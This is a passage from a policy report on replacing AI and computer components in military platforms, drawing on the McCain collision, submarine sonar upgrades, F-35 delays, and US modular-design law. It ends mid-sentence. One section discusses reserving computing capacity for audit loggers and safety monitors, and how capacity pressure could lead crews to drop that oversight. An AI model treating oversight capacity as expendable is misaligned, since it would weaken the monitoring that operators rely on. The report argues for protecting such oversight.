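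The accident investigators noted, in a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, that physical throttles make it easier for a sailor to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed. They would have made the McCain's mismatched shaft speeds easier to spot, but they help less with accidental transfers of steering. To address those, the NTSB asked the Navy to keep destroyers with the new bridge in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, to write proper procedures for transferring control, and to make sailors demonstrate that they could follow them.

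The Navy planned to start refitting destroyers with physical throttles in the summer of 2020, three years after the collision, beginning with USS Ramage. According to TechSpot, USS Ted Stevens was to be the first new destroyer built with them. Crews were still learning to use the throttles in May 2023, when sailors from USS Fitzgerald attended a course at a Navy engineering centre in Philadelphia (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). These reports show the work had moved beyond planning but do not give the number of ships refitted.

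### Keeping track of who is in control

A component can meet its specification and still make it harder for the crew to tell who or what is in control. The NTSB found no malfunction in the McCain's steering. Even during the emergency, the ship would probably have passed a test of whether the rudder obeyed the station in control. Engineers would also have needed to test whether the people on the bridge knew which station that was.

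An AI component adds another possible answer to that question. Suppose a destroyer has a model that can steer around traffic and returns control to the helmsman when another vessel comes within a mile. Its replacement is better at avoiding ships, so the supplier sets it to return control at half a mile. Both models meet their specifications. But a helmsman used to the first may see a ship at three-quarters of a mile and assume he is steering when the model still is. Staff who move to a new language model have to go through similar relearning.

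One remedy is to change the component without changing the controls. When Boeing introduced fly-by-wire, which carries the pilot's commands electronically, on its 777 airliner, it kept conventional controls and worked to make the aircraft respond as pilots expected. The US Navy review cites this as good practice. For a ship's AI, the navy could keep the displays, alarms and rules for handing over control in its own software, outside the model, and require every new model to work with them. The navy would then set the half-mile rule itself, rather than have it change with the supplier. However, a familiar display can hide a change in how the model behind it behaves.

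Crews therefore also need retraining. The Navy's submarine force already had a clear rule for this. Its instructions to one submarine awaiting modernisation listed the qualifications the new equipment would invalidate and how the crew would regain them. The McCain's instructions, which arrived only three months before installation began, were ambiguous about qualifications and left out training requirements for the enlisted sailors who would stand watch at the helm.

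The navy could require full requalification when the controls, modes or handover rules change, and a shorter exercise when only the model's performance changes. Cancelling every qualification with each new model would be excessive on a ship that may go through forty models. The navy would also have to keep track of sailors who move between ships. The temporary helmsmen on the McCain had learned on different equipment, and the review found wide variation even among ships of the same class. Frequent model replacement would add to that variation unless the navy updated the whole class together.

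### What to test with the crew

Before accepting a refit, the navy should test an ordinary crew, including its least experienced members, on changes of control in a simulator. Instructors could transfer control without warning and time how long the crew takes to find out who or what is steering. The McCain collision gives a rough standard for that time. The tanker was 580 yards away when the helmsman reported the problem, and a ship at 20 knots covers that distance in a little over 50 seconds.

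Testers should also check what happens to the orders in force when control is transferred. On the McCain, the rudder went to the centre, and a correction the helmsman had been making continuously was lost. A model steering the ship would make many such corrections, and a sailor taking over might not know about any of them. It may be safest for the rudder to hold its last position until an order comes from the new station, but only trials can show whether crews handle that better.

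Some exercises should involve false alarms. The McCain's crew responded to a failure that had not happened, and in doing so transferred control several more times. To train crews on an AI component, instructors could make a working model appear to fail.

The fallback mode, with the AI switched off, needs its own trials. The McCain's backup manual mode lacked a protection that the computerised mode had, so a simpler mode is not automatically safer. The trials should use the number of people who will actually be on watch, at night and in heavy traffic, because a fallback that needs three experienced operators is useless on a ship that now carries one. Crews would then have to practise using the fallback regularly. The mistake with the rudder at aft steering showed that an emergency station can make matters worse when the people sent there are not ready to use it.

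All this takes time that crews may not have. The McCain was based in Japan, where almost every US warship had at least one expired training certification in 2017. The plans meant to manage the risk mostly recorded the missed training and gave a new date for it. Retraining for each new model could easily be postponed in the same way unless the navy set aside the time before approving the refit. The US Navy review concluded that modernisation of bridge controls should not go ahead if proper assessment of how people would use them, testing ashore and qualification were too expensive or slow.

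## Replacing onboard computers: US submarine sonar and the F-35

A navy can postpone a ship's new bridge, but it can't keep the old computers running for forty years, because manufacturers will stop making the parts. In the late 1990s the US submarine force began replacing its sonar computers on a regular schedule. The F-35 fighter programme instead took on one large replacement, which halted deliveries for a year. Both cases mainly involve conventional software, but new AI models will also need new computers, and so will any logger or safety monitor that officials later want to add.

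### Managing obsolescence

The Pentagon's term for parts becoming unavailable is "diminishing manufacturing sources and material shortages". The Defense Standardization Program's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* defines this as the loss, or impending loss, of a manufacturer or supplier, including one that stops supporting a piece of software. The current edition of the department's guidebook on the subject, SD-22, is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages* (2022).

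SD-22 divides the work into six steps, which the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) lists as prepare, identify, assess, analyse, implement and strategise. A programme office needs a list of every part and software product in its equipment. It asks suppliers how long they expect to make or support each one, works out which losses would matter and when, and then chooses a remedy.

One remedy is a last-time purchase, in which the buyer orders enough of a part to meet all its future needs. Suppose 60 ships each have 10 processor cards and 5 per cent of the cards fail every year. The navy will use 30 cards a year, so it needs 1,050 to last 35 years but only 120 to last until a planned replacement in four years. The larger order ties up money for decades. If the failure rate turns out to be 7 per cent, the 1,050 cards will run out after 25 years.

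A substitute part from another manufacturer avoids the large order, but engineers have to check that it behaves the same way. If no substitute exists, they may have to redesign the circuit board, or the whole unit, around parts that are still on sale. A technology refresh replaces computers or software at planned intervals, so engineers can deal with many ageing parts in one redesign and one round of tests. An article in the Defense Standardization Program Journal's *Parts and Material Lifecycle Management* (2021) urges programmes to use such upgrades both to reduce obsolescence and to help pay for resolving it.

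SD-22 describes nine remedies and gives an average cost for each. Those averages come from a 2014 Department of Commerce study, according to *New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022), so they are a weak guide to what a processor shortage would cost today. It is cheaper to plan for obsolescence during design. DAU's *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages (DMSMS)* advises engineers to choose designs that delay the loss of parts and make a low-cost remedy more likely when a part is lost.

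The main international standard for managing obsolescence is IEC 62402, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The 2007 edition only gave guidance. The current edition, IEC's *Obsolescence management* (2019), sets requirements and covers all technologies and items, so a buyer can write it into a contract for software as well as electronics. A successor, IEC's *Obsolescence management Part 1*, is still in development.

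A navy that makes a last-time purchase of an AI model can store a perfect copy for almost nothing, but the copy will run only on certain processors with certain supporting software, and suppliers will discontinue those too. Nobody will fix newly discovered security flaws in the stored software unless the navy has arranged for it. Moving the model to a new processor can also change its outputs slightly, because the two chips may round numbers differently, so the navy has to test it again. An obsolescence plan for the model therefore has to list everything needed to run it and the tools needed to retrain it.

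### Separating sonar software from its computers

In the mid-1990s the US Navy realised that foreign submarines had become much quieter and that it had lost its advantage in detecting them by sound. Developing a new sonar the traditional way would have taken ten years or more, and the Navy could not afford it. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006), a Naval Postgraduate School case study that draws on interviews with participants, describes what the submarine force did instead. "COTS" stands for commercial off-the-shelf, meaning products already on general sale.

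A submarine's sonar has arrays of underwater microphones, computers that pick out faint sounds from the background, and displays for the operators. The A-RCI programme kept the existing arrays and upgraded the processing behind them (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What is the U.S. Navy Acoustics-Rapid COTS Insertion (A-RCI) program?*). This limited the work to the part of the sonar that was ageing fastest and was easiest for engineers to reach.

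Like many older naval systems, the sonar ran on a single integrated program. Its processors were specially developed. The engineers first separated the software from the hardware with a layer called middleware. A detection program requests sound data or display space from the middleware, which passes the request to whatever processor is fitted. When the Navy changes the processor, engineers adapt the middleware and keep the detection program. The engineers also divided the software into modules so that they could change one without changing the others.

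The engineers tried to control only some of the interfaces between the modules. Pentagon guidance that Boudreau reproduces warns that a large system may have thousands of interfaces and that managing them all would be very costly. It recommends concentrating on the key ones, such as those between parts that change quickly and parts that stay the same.

Before the change, crews could use any of several displays for the towed-array sonar, which listens through microphones on a long cable behind the submarine. With the first new software build, they could use only one.

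The Navy then put hardware and software on separate schedules. It produced a new software build every year and chose new commercial processors every two years. Each submarine received new software about every two years and new processors about every four. A developer who missed the deadline for one build had to wait for the next, so one late algorithm did not delay everything else.

### Choosing algorithms with recorded sea data

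The Navy opened the work on detection algorithms to small companies, universities and government laboratories as well as large contractors. Johnson (2004), in *The A‐RCI Process Leadership and Management Principles*, an article by the programme's deputy manager, puts competition between ideas first among the reasons for its success. Each year's candidates went through four steps:

1. Navy specialists surveyed existing research for promising algorithms and judged how mature each was and how much computing it would need.
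2. They ran the more mature algorithms on the same recordings of real submarines and ocean noise, and scored them with the same measures.
3. An integrator combined the successful algorithms into a complete processing system, and an independent group tested that system on real recordings, with sailors taking part.
4. The same group tested the build at sea and collected new recordings for later use.

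The programme required real recordings because artificial data had done little to reveal problems or predict how an algorithm would perform in the fleet. A group of developers, evaluators and sailors reviewed the results. Lockheed Martin, which would install the finished system, had no say in choosing the winners. A Navy laboratory that would normally have acted as the technical authority gave up that role because it had entered the competition.

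A navy could test AI models in much the same way. If it owns a large library of sensor recordings and knows which vessels were present in each, it can test any supplier's model without seeing how the supplier trained it. The navy can also keep the library when it replaces a model, so it can compare the model of 2045 with its predecessor. As with test images, some of the recordings would have to stay hidden from suppliers. The sonar programme gave developers feedback from its tests, but it kept both "open" and "closed" data sets, presumably for this reason.

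The library of recordings covers only conditions that somebody has already met, so it will not include a new type of submarine. Even after success on recordings and at sea, the programme office had to certify the complete sonar separately once the integrator had installed the new build.

### Results, costs and strains

Boudreau reports that processing capability rose sevenfold within eighteen months. He also reproduces a comparison from one of Johnson's briefings, dated July 2002, of operators using the old towed-array processing and two of the new builds:

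| Measure | Old sonar | 1998 build | 2000 build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection success rate | 23% | 49% | 87% |
| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| First detection and classification | Baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
| Time holding contact | Baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

These are large gains. Detections rose while false alarms fell, so the operators were not simply reporting more of what they heard. But the figures come from the programme's own management, and they do not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster processors. The last row may understate the improvement, because operators could not hold a contact after the recording ended.

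Boudreau cites a preliminary Navy comparison, based on ten years of data, in which the old sonar cost nearly five times as much as the new one to develop, produce and maintain. The Navy was still checking that figure in 2006. Processing alone cost one-sixtieth as much as it had on the specially developed processors. Commercial computers were getting much cheaper in those years anyway, but the Navy could benefit only because its software no longer depended on the old hardware.

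Because the schedule was so rapid, submarines with several generations of sonar were at sea together, and operators and technicians might have to know more than one. Boudreau points out that this had been true of many military systems for years. Upgrades and trials also gave crews extra work in port and at sea, and instructors had to keep revising their courses. Johnson told Boudreau that training had once lagged up to three years behind new equipment and now lagged by days.

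Testing caused more trouble because the Navy's operational testers preferred to test the whole system end to end, which took too long and cost too much to repeat for every annual build. In 2005 their command published a framework for combining their tests with those of the developers and contractors. The programme also needed research, purchasing and support money every year, whereas the Pentagon usually funds these as successive stages. If the Navy adopts the thirteen-week builds it has asked industry about and installs every one on each submarine, a crew will receive eight builds every two years, where it used to receive one.

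### The F-35's new computer

The F-35's Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software. It provides more processing power and memory than the previous computer, and many of the aircraft's planned Block 4 upgrades depend on it. Block 4 includes new weapons, radar improvements and a collision-avoidance system.

GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) traces a three-year delay in TR-3 to several problems. The main processor's design was immature, and its supplier delivered too few units, late and with defects. New sensors that show pilots their surroundings and detect missiles were not ready. The software was unstable on the ground and in flight, with faults in the radar and cockpit displays, and test pilots found that it did not start reliably.

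In July 2023 these problems stopped deliveries, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025). Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft and parked them at its own facilities. A year later the Pentagon began accepting them with software good enough for training but not for combat, partly to avoid having more than 100 aircraft, worth some $9 billion, parked there. The general commanding US air forces in Europe warned that the TR-3 problems were not over, according to Losey (2024), *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*.

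By May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted 174 F-35s that could not fight, and it was withholding about $5 million on each. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. Lockheed could no longer earn more than $100 million in fees set aside for on-time delivery, so the programme office paid it that money to improve its software laboratories instead. Better laboratories may well have been necessary, but the Pentagon was paying for them years after development began. GAO recommended checking how many aircraft Lockheed could deliver on time, and still listed that recommendation as open in 2026.

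In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 new Block 4 capabilities by 2026. It now expects to finish a smaller set in 2031 at the earliest and has postponed or dropped the rest.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment*, published in June 2026, still showed the effects. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time in which US F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. Air Force officials blamed the decline in 2025 partly on new aircraft that arrived unable to perform missions because of software delays, and partly on scarce parts and corrosion. The Air Force wanted 65 per cent of its own version, the F-35A, to be fully capable that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*.

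Older aircraft can also receive the new computer. In June 2026 a Navy depot completed its first conversions of F-35Bs, which can land vertically (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). Until the conversions are finished, the fleet will have two generations of computer. The programme office told GAO that the F-35 already flies in several configurations, each with its own maintenance practices and spare parts.

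A delay to TR-3 did far more damage than a delay to a sonar algorithm because much more depended on it. F-35 production had moved to the new computer before its software worked, so every new aircraft had to wait for the same fix. In the sonar programme, a faulty algorithm could be left out of a build while the submarines kept the version they had. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the F-35, whose central processor supports many of the aircraft's functions at once, whereas the Navy could rebuild a submarine's sonar without touching its steering or reactor. A buyer can still avoid some of this risk by installing the old computer until the new one can do everything the old one did, if the buyer has enough old parts, perhaps from a last-time purchase.

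The two programmes also differed in how they tested software. The F-35 has an advanced simulator for missions that crews cannot rehearse in the real world, but officials told GAO that its configuration was about a year behind the fleet's. The programme used it for testing and training, but not to guide the design of new software. A simulator that is a year out of date would be little help to a navy that replaces its AI model every year.

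### Space, power and cooling

Commercial processors took up less room than the sonar's old ones, so the Navy filled the freed space in the cabinets with spare modules and kept them switched on. If a module failed, the crew could transfer its job to a spare without opening the cabinet, and repairs could wait until the submarine came home. Nobody had planned to use the space this way at the outset, although Johnson's *Changes in Submarine Sonar*, a set of briefing slides posted in 2022, lists room for growth and savings in space and weight among the programme's aims.

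The F-35 has the opposite problem. In 2008 programme officials recognised that the aircraft would need more electrical power and cooling than planned, but decided it was too late to redesign the engine because its design and verification were complete. The engine has had to work harder than its makers intended, and officials estimate that the extra wear will add $38 billion to the programme's lifetime cost.

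The remedy has two parts. The first is Pratt & Whitney's upgrade of the engine core, which passed a design review in September 2026 (Satam, 2026, *F135 Engine Core Upgrade Completes Risk Reduction Design Review*). GAO's 2025 report gives 2031 as the planned start of production. The second part, an improved system for managing power and heat, should enter production in 2033, which is 25 years after the programme identified the shortage. The upgrades that need this system are due the same year, which leaves little or no time for delays.

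Spare capacity reduces performance much more on a fighter than on a submarine. A larger generator or cooling system takes up space and adds weight, which can reduce the aircraft's range or the weapons it can carry on every flight, even if nobody uses the extra capacity. The F-35's designers had good reason to keep the margin small. But $38 billion is a high price for making it too small, and that figure doesn't account for crews' wait for upgrades.

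### Who holds the data

Several people in the sonar programme told Boudreau that a company with rights to one part of a weapon system can use them as leverage over the rest. The prevailing view was that companies should make their rights available as a condition of entering the competition, so that the Navy could share code and design information among the participants. The programme's lawyers and managers had to work out the terms as they went along. The Navy controlled both the recordings and the competition rules, so it could judge new work without relying on the company that had written it.

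The F-35 programme bought far less of this access. GAO warned in 2014 that if the Pentagon didn't consider early on what technical data it needed, the data might be unavailable or unaffordable years later. It recommended listing the data the government already owned, the critical data it still needed and the cost of acquiring it. The Pentagon agreed but had not fully carried out the recommendation by June 2026.

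This has limited the maintenance that military technicians can do. In 2023 officials said that many projects to expand it had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations took too long. In 2025 GAO found that technicians could not repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help. The programme's new support plan will need an estimated $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031, and GAO says the plan does not address this long-standing problem.

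Some of the information the government does hold is poorly organized. Lockheed has delivered F-35s with 830 different known departures from the contract's specifications, 475 of which were still unresolved in March 2025. Officials said most carried little risk but could not provide supporting data, because the details were spread across hundreds of documents. An auditor investigating an AI component would have the same difficulty if each model's known faults were recorded in a separate file.

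Lockheed built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track each F-35's parts and maintenance and to support mission planning. In 2020 GAO reported that missing or inaccurate records sometimes led ALIS to show an aircraft as unfit to fly when it was ready, and that maintenance crews spent many hours working around such errors. The Pentagon had announced in January 2020 that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), but new software does not by itself correct old records. A navy that trained a maintenance model on such records would build the same errors into it.

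The Pentagon may have another opportunity to bargain. In October 2026 it announced a framework agreement with Lockheed for ten years of F-35 production. *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s* (Satam, 2026) describes the agreement as subject to approval by Congress. An order of that size gives the Pentagon some leverage until the terms are final.

### Reserving capacity for later oversight

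Suppose officials decide in 2040 that a destroyer's recognition model needs an audit logger to record its inputs and outputs, and a safety monitor, a separate program that can override it. Both need processing time, memory, electricity, cooling and a connection to the model's data. If the ship has no spare capacity, the navy must remove something else or rebuild part of the ship.

The following budget for one shipboard computer cabinet is hypothetical. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so one column covers both power and cooling.

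| Item | Share of processing capacity | Power and heat |
|---|---|---|
| Combat software | 45% | 900 watts |
| Recognition model | 25% | 500 watts |
| Audit logger | 4% | 100 watts |
| Safety monitor | 6% | 150 watts |
| Total | 80% | 1,650 watts |
| Cabinet's limit | 100% | 2,000 watts |

Everything fits, with a fifth of the processing capacity left over. If the supplier then offers a better model that needs twice as much computing and twice as much power, the total rises to 105 per cent of capacity and 2,150 watts, which is over both limits. Without the logger and the monitor, the total would be 95 per cent and 1,900 watts, and the new model would fit, so a captain who wanted it would have a reason to give up the oversight. The contract should therefore reserve the 10 per cent and the 250 watts for oversight and forbid suppliers from using them for anything else.

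The navy might also want to run the new model beside the old one for a few months, with only the old one connected to the weapons display, to see where their outputs differ. Running both would take 130 per cent of the cabinet's capacity and 2,650 watts. The navy could avoid this load by using the logger to record sensor data at sea, then running the new model on it ashore.

The logger's storage needs its own estimate. A camera that sends ten half-megabyte images a second produces 432 gigabytes a day, or about 39 terabytes in a 90-day deployment. If the logger keeps only the 5 per cent of images in which the model flags a vessel, it needs about 2 terabytes. But it would then discard the images in which the model missed every vessel, and an auditor may need those most. Keeping a random sample of the other images too would help the auditor estimate how often such misses occur.

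Average processor use can understate what the safety monitor needs. A monitor that uses 6 per cent of the processor over an hour may still have to respond within a tenth of a second while a missile attack is keeping every other program busy. It therefore needs either a guaranteed share of the processor or a processor of its own. Engineers should test it with all the other software running at full load.

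Buying all this computing power in 2027 and leaving it idle until 2040 would be wasteful. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major US weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. If a new generation of hardware arrives every four years, a processor chosen at the start of such a programme would be three generations old on delivery. Cabinet space, electrical supply, cooling and cabling are hard to add later, so the designers should provide a margin of each for the platform's whole life. Processing power and memory get cheaper, so the navy can instead reserve a share of them in each new generation of computers.

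Designers must judge how large the lifelong margin should be. On a destroyer, a few hundred watts and a partly empty cabinet cost little compared with the price of the ship. The same allowance is harder to justify on a fighter, where the designers might provide a small processor for the logger and the monitor from the start and accept having no room for a second model. In both cases they should estimate the needs of later models before they finish the engine or generator, because the F-35 programme discovered its shortage after its engine was finished.

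## The US law requiring modular designs, and what auditors found

A new component needs spare power and cooling, and it also has to connect to the equipment around it. In 2016 the US Congress passed a law meant to open those connections to competing suppliers. It requires weapon programmes to use, as far as practicable, a modular open systems approach (MOSA), which means building platforms from separable modules with published interfaces. The law does not mention AI, but an AI component can be a module just as a radar or an engine can.

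### What the law requires

The requirement is in sections 4401 to 4403 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces. It first covered major defence acquisition programmes approved after 1 January 2019 to start technology or system development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), an audit of how the Pentagon has applied the law, puts the threshold for a major programme at $525 million of development spending or about $3.1 billion of procurement, in 2020 prices. In January 2021 Congress extended the requirement to all other defence acquisition programmes.

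The definition, as Congress had amended it by the end of 2024, has four parts:

1. The design is modular, and the modules connect through defined interfaces.
2. Somebody verifies that the interfaces follow widely supported standards, or that the contractor has delivered a full description of them.
3. Engineers can add, remove or replace major components throughout the platform's life.
4. The programme complies with separate rules on technical data rights.

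A module must be able to run without needing specific other components to run at the same time, communicate through interfaces, and work in new combinations with other systems. A warship's recognition model would probably qualify if it ran as a separate program, but not if the contractor had compiled it into the combat system.

The duty to use modular designs applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the statute does not define "practicable". Under section 4402 of the U.S. Code, a major programme cannot pass Milestone B, the approval to begin full development, until the responsible official finds in writing either that a modular open approach is not practicable, or that the programme has clearly defined interfaces, uses common standards where suitable ones exist, and has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights. The statute does not require a calculation of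 costs and savings to support a finding that the approach is not practicable.

Some discretion makes sense, since a missile that flies once and a destroyer that serves for forty years need different designs. But a programme office has a reason to find modularity impracticable, because it pays for the modular design from its own development budget, while most of the savings come years later, when other people are in charge.

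### What an interface description leaves out

The 2021 act also directed the Pentagon to write regulations requiring contractors to deliver information about software interfaces: the exact format of the data, how that format relates to existing standards, and what each item of data means.

Suppose the recognition model sends the combat system the message "2, 0.90". The format specification requires the first number to be a whole number from 1 to 4 and the second to be between 0 and 1. The explanation of meaning defines 2 as "fishing boat" and the second number as the model's confidence. Without the explanation, a competitor could build a model that connects perfectly but reports every warship as a fishing boat.

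Two models can follow the same fully described interface and still not be interchangeable. Labels reported with a confidence of 0.90 may be right nine times in ten from one model but seven times in ten from another. If the combat system has an officer check only labels below 0.80, changing from the first model to the second would triple the error rate among labels reported at 0.90, which the officer wouldn't be checking. The navy would have to measure how well each new model's confidence matches its accuracy, and move the threshold if necessary.

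### Who may share the data

A competitor can use an interface description only if the government has the right to pass it on. Under the Pentagon's usual contract rules, that right depends mainly on who paid for the development.

| Who paid | Usual government rights | Can the government give it to a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose rights | Yes, for government work but not for commercial sale |
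| The supplier | Limited rights in technical data, restricted rights in software | Generally only with the supplier's permission |

Congress made an exception for interfaces in 2016. According to GAO's summary, the government receives government purpose rights in technical data about a major interface in a modular open system even if the supplier paid for all of the interface's development. The government must negotiate reasonable compensation, and the Secretary of Defense can agree to different rights. This is a sensible compromise for replacing modules, because a competitor learns how to connect a module while the first supplier keeps the inner workings secret. However, an auditor would need some of the information that the supplier keeps secret.

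A right to share data is also useless if the contract never required the supplier to hand the data over. The F-35 programme has had this problem for years because it bought too little technical data at the start.

These rules don't fit trained models well. The Pentagon's standard definition of software covers programs and source code but excludes databases, so a supplier could dispute how to classify a model's weights or the images used to train it. Many AI models are also commercial products, which the government normally buys on the same licence terms as other customers. A contract for an AI component should therefore name the model, training data, test results and logs separately and state the government's rights in each.

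### Amendments and reforms since 2025

Congress revises defence procurement law every year in the National Defense Authorization Act. President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 act on 18 December 2025. It created a duty to find gaps in technical data, according to *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Pentagon had until March 2026 to set up a digital system for tracking the data and software it needs to repair major weapon systems. If it lacks data that a contract already requires, it must pursue the contractor for access. If the contract never required the data, it must ask the contractor for options, such as a priced licence.

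Congress's explanatory statement blamed the gaps on poor planning and resourcing by the Pentagon, not on weak law. The final act omitted "right to repair" provisions that both chambers had considered, after manufacturers objected that they could lose intellectual property rights.

Under another provision, if a contract cites a document without stating which version applies, the version in force when the government asked for bids now applies. A 2027 contract that names a safety standard but no version could therefore hold a model delivered in 2050 to the 2027 edition. Australia's Seasprite contract similarly stayed tied to superseded airworthiness rules.

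Congress also considered proposals to change the MOSA requirement itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2026 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a bill that would have required non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces without prescribing industry-wide standards. The House Armed Services Committee had its own section on MOSA, and a section with almost the same title appears in its *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, which suggests that the 2026 act had not settled the matter.

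Right-to-repair proposals also returned in the defence policy bills for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026) reports that a bipartisan House amendment would give the Pentagon government purpose rights in technical data and software by default. Contractors would have to justify tighter restrictions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* also puts the burden of proof on contractors, although War on the Rocks describes the Senate's version as narrower. Robertson's *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (2026) reports that defence companies warned that wider access could weaken their intellectual property, while some legal scholars replied that the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets.

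Reversing the default would strengthen the government's position in negotiations, but it might not help much with AI. The Senate text that Defense Daily quotes covers data and software "delivered under a contract" for noncommercial products. It would probably not cover commercial AI models, or training data that the contract did not require the supplier to deliver.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes two Pentagon memoranda from November 2025. One aimed to make the acquisition system faster and more flexible, and the other ordered the end of the joint process for setting weapon requirements. Under the manual for that process, anyone proposing a new weapon was asked to describe whether it would use a MOSA, so ending the process removes one early prompt to consider one. But an acquisition strategy issued the same month directs the new portfolio acquisition executives, each responsible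 for a group of programmes, to use modular open systems as much as possible.

### What GAO found in twenty programmes

For its 2025 audit, GAO reviewed nine major programmes and eleven "middle tier" ones, which aim to finish prototyping or fielding within five years. Fourteen of the twenty (five major and nine middle-tier) reported using a modular open systems approach (MOSA) to at least some extent. GAO did not check whether their designs were technically modular, so this is a count of programmes that reported following the law, and some may have done very little.

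Only four programmes specified the minimum set of major components in their requests for proposals. The Navy's Constellation-class frigate was among the fourteen, but its request for proposals and engineering plan did not identify the components, although this was required. Officials responsible for checking such documents told GAO they had limited capacity to do so and relied on their subordinates. If the government doesn't specify where one module ends and another begins, the contractor can choose boundaries that make its own products hard to remove.

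None of the twenty programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits of a MOSA. Officials at three programmes that had decided against a MOSA cited cost, but GAO points out that acquisition may account for only 30 per cent of a weapon's lifetime cost. The rest comes later, when modularity should bring most of its savings.

The Air Force, for example, first planned a modular open design for the B-52's new radar, so that it could take new technology through 2050 and beyond. It then told the programme to use an existing radar to save development money. Adapting that radar to an open design would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million, and officials decided after an informal analysis that this was not practicable. They also worried about delay, although test failures and other problems later set the programme back by ten months. The decision may have been right, but nobody had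 estimated what decades of upgrades to a closed radar would cost.

Two missile programmes show how much the use of modular designs depends on senior officials. The Navy and the Air Force were both adapting the same older missile. The Navy's programme decided it lacked the money for a MOSA and did not obtain the necessary data rights. The Air Force's programme first proposed repackaging the Navy's design to fit inside the F-35. Senior officials rejected that plan because every later upgrade would have required extensive work on a proprietary design. They told the programme to obtain the interface data rights and use the Air Force's modular standard for air-launched weapons. The programme expects this to make development slower and more expensive. It forecasts that later changes will be much quicker and cheaper, but those savings have yet to be demonstrated.

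GAO also found that the Pentagon's policy for middle-tier programmes did not explain how the law applied to them. The department revised the policy in November 2024 but did not add an explanation because, according to an official, the subject had been raised too late. Since nine of the eleven middle-tier programmes reported using a MOSA anyway, the omission is more likely to cause uneven planning than outright refusal to use one. The Pentagon began work in 2012 on regulations to help programmes obtain data rights, and was still drafting them in October 2024. Industry groups had objected that the proposals demanded more rights than the government needed.

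The Pentagon agreed with all 14 of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists three as implemented, through a guidebook for the whole department, another for the Navy, and an updated guide for the Army. The other 11 are open. They include identifying the money and experts that each service needs, coordinating modular designs across programmes, and developing a method for comparing costs and benefits. In June 2026 a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not pursuing such a method.

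The representative also said that the department planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would make clear that they expected every programme to use a MOSA, and specialists would shape each one. The Air Force missile suggests that this can work when leaders insist. But a platform will serve under many leaders, and without written requirements or a cost comparison, later leaders may struggle to tell why a programme made its choices.

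### The Littoral Combat Ship

The US Navy's best-known modular platform, the Littoral Combat Ship, predates the law. It is a small, fast warship for coastal waters, which the Navy bought in two designs. The Navy planned three sets of equipment for it, called mission packages, one each for fighting small boats, hunting submarines and clearing mines. Each package combined weapons or sensors with aircraft, uncrewed vehicles and specialist sailors. A ship could swap one package for another in port in a few days.

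The first Littoral Combat Ship, USS Freedom, entered service in 2008. By 2012 Navy planners had realised that changing a ship's mission package could take weeks, because the equipment and specialists first had to reach the port. In 2016 the Navy gave up routinely swapping packages and decided to assign each operational ship to one mission. It cancelled the submarine-hunting package in 2022 after trouble with the towed sonar. The mine-clearing package was not ready for initial service until 2023.

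The ships had standard spaces and connections for the packages, but these were useful only once there was working equipment to plug in. The Navy was designing the ships and much of their equipment at the same time, and the equipment proved harder. The Navy would have needed spare crews as well as spare equipment, because sailors who have practised hunting submarines cannot quickly become expert mine-hunters. It also had to test the packages on two different types of ship.

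An AI component would avoid the transport problem, because the navy can send a new model to a ship electronically. The navy would still need a working alternative, a trained crew and test results for that model on that ship. Even with an open interface, a navy may have no other model to connect, so if it wants to be able to replace a supplier's model, it should keep a second one tested and ready, even if it is less accurate, and have crews practise with it.

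The Littoral Combat Ship's modular design did bring some benefits, because the Navy could change equipment and keep the ships. The package for fighting small boats was meant to use an Army missile, and the Navy eventually fitted a different one after the Army cancelled it in 2010. The Navy also replaced an unreliable uncrewed mine-hunting vehicle with another craft. Modularity does not explain all of the programme's troubles, which included serious machinery faults in one of the two ship designs. But the Navy is still looking for a satisfactory small warship. It replaced the programme with the Constellation frigate, then in November 2025 stopped work on four of the six frigates under contract. GAO describes the next design, FF(X), as the Navy's third attempt.

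### The cost of dividing a system

A modular design usually costs more at first because engineers have to define the boundaries between modules, write and test the interfaces, and sometimes buy the rights to them. The extra work can also delay a weapon that troops need urgently. The Navy gave this risk of delay as its reason for not using a MOSA in its prototype hypersonic missile, whose closed design came from an earlier project.

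Whether the extra cost pays off depends on how often the component will be replaced. Suppose an open interface costs $50 million and makes each later replacement $20 million cheaper. The table discounts future savings by 3 per cent a year, because a dollar saved in thirty years is worth less than one spent today.

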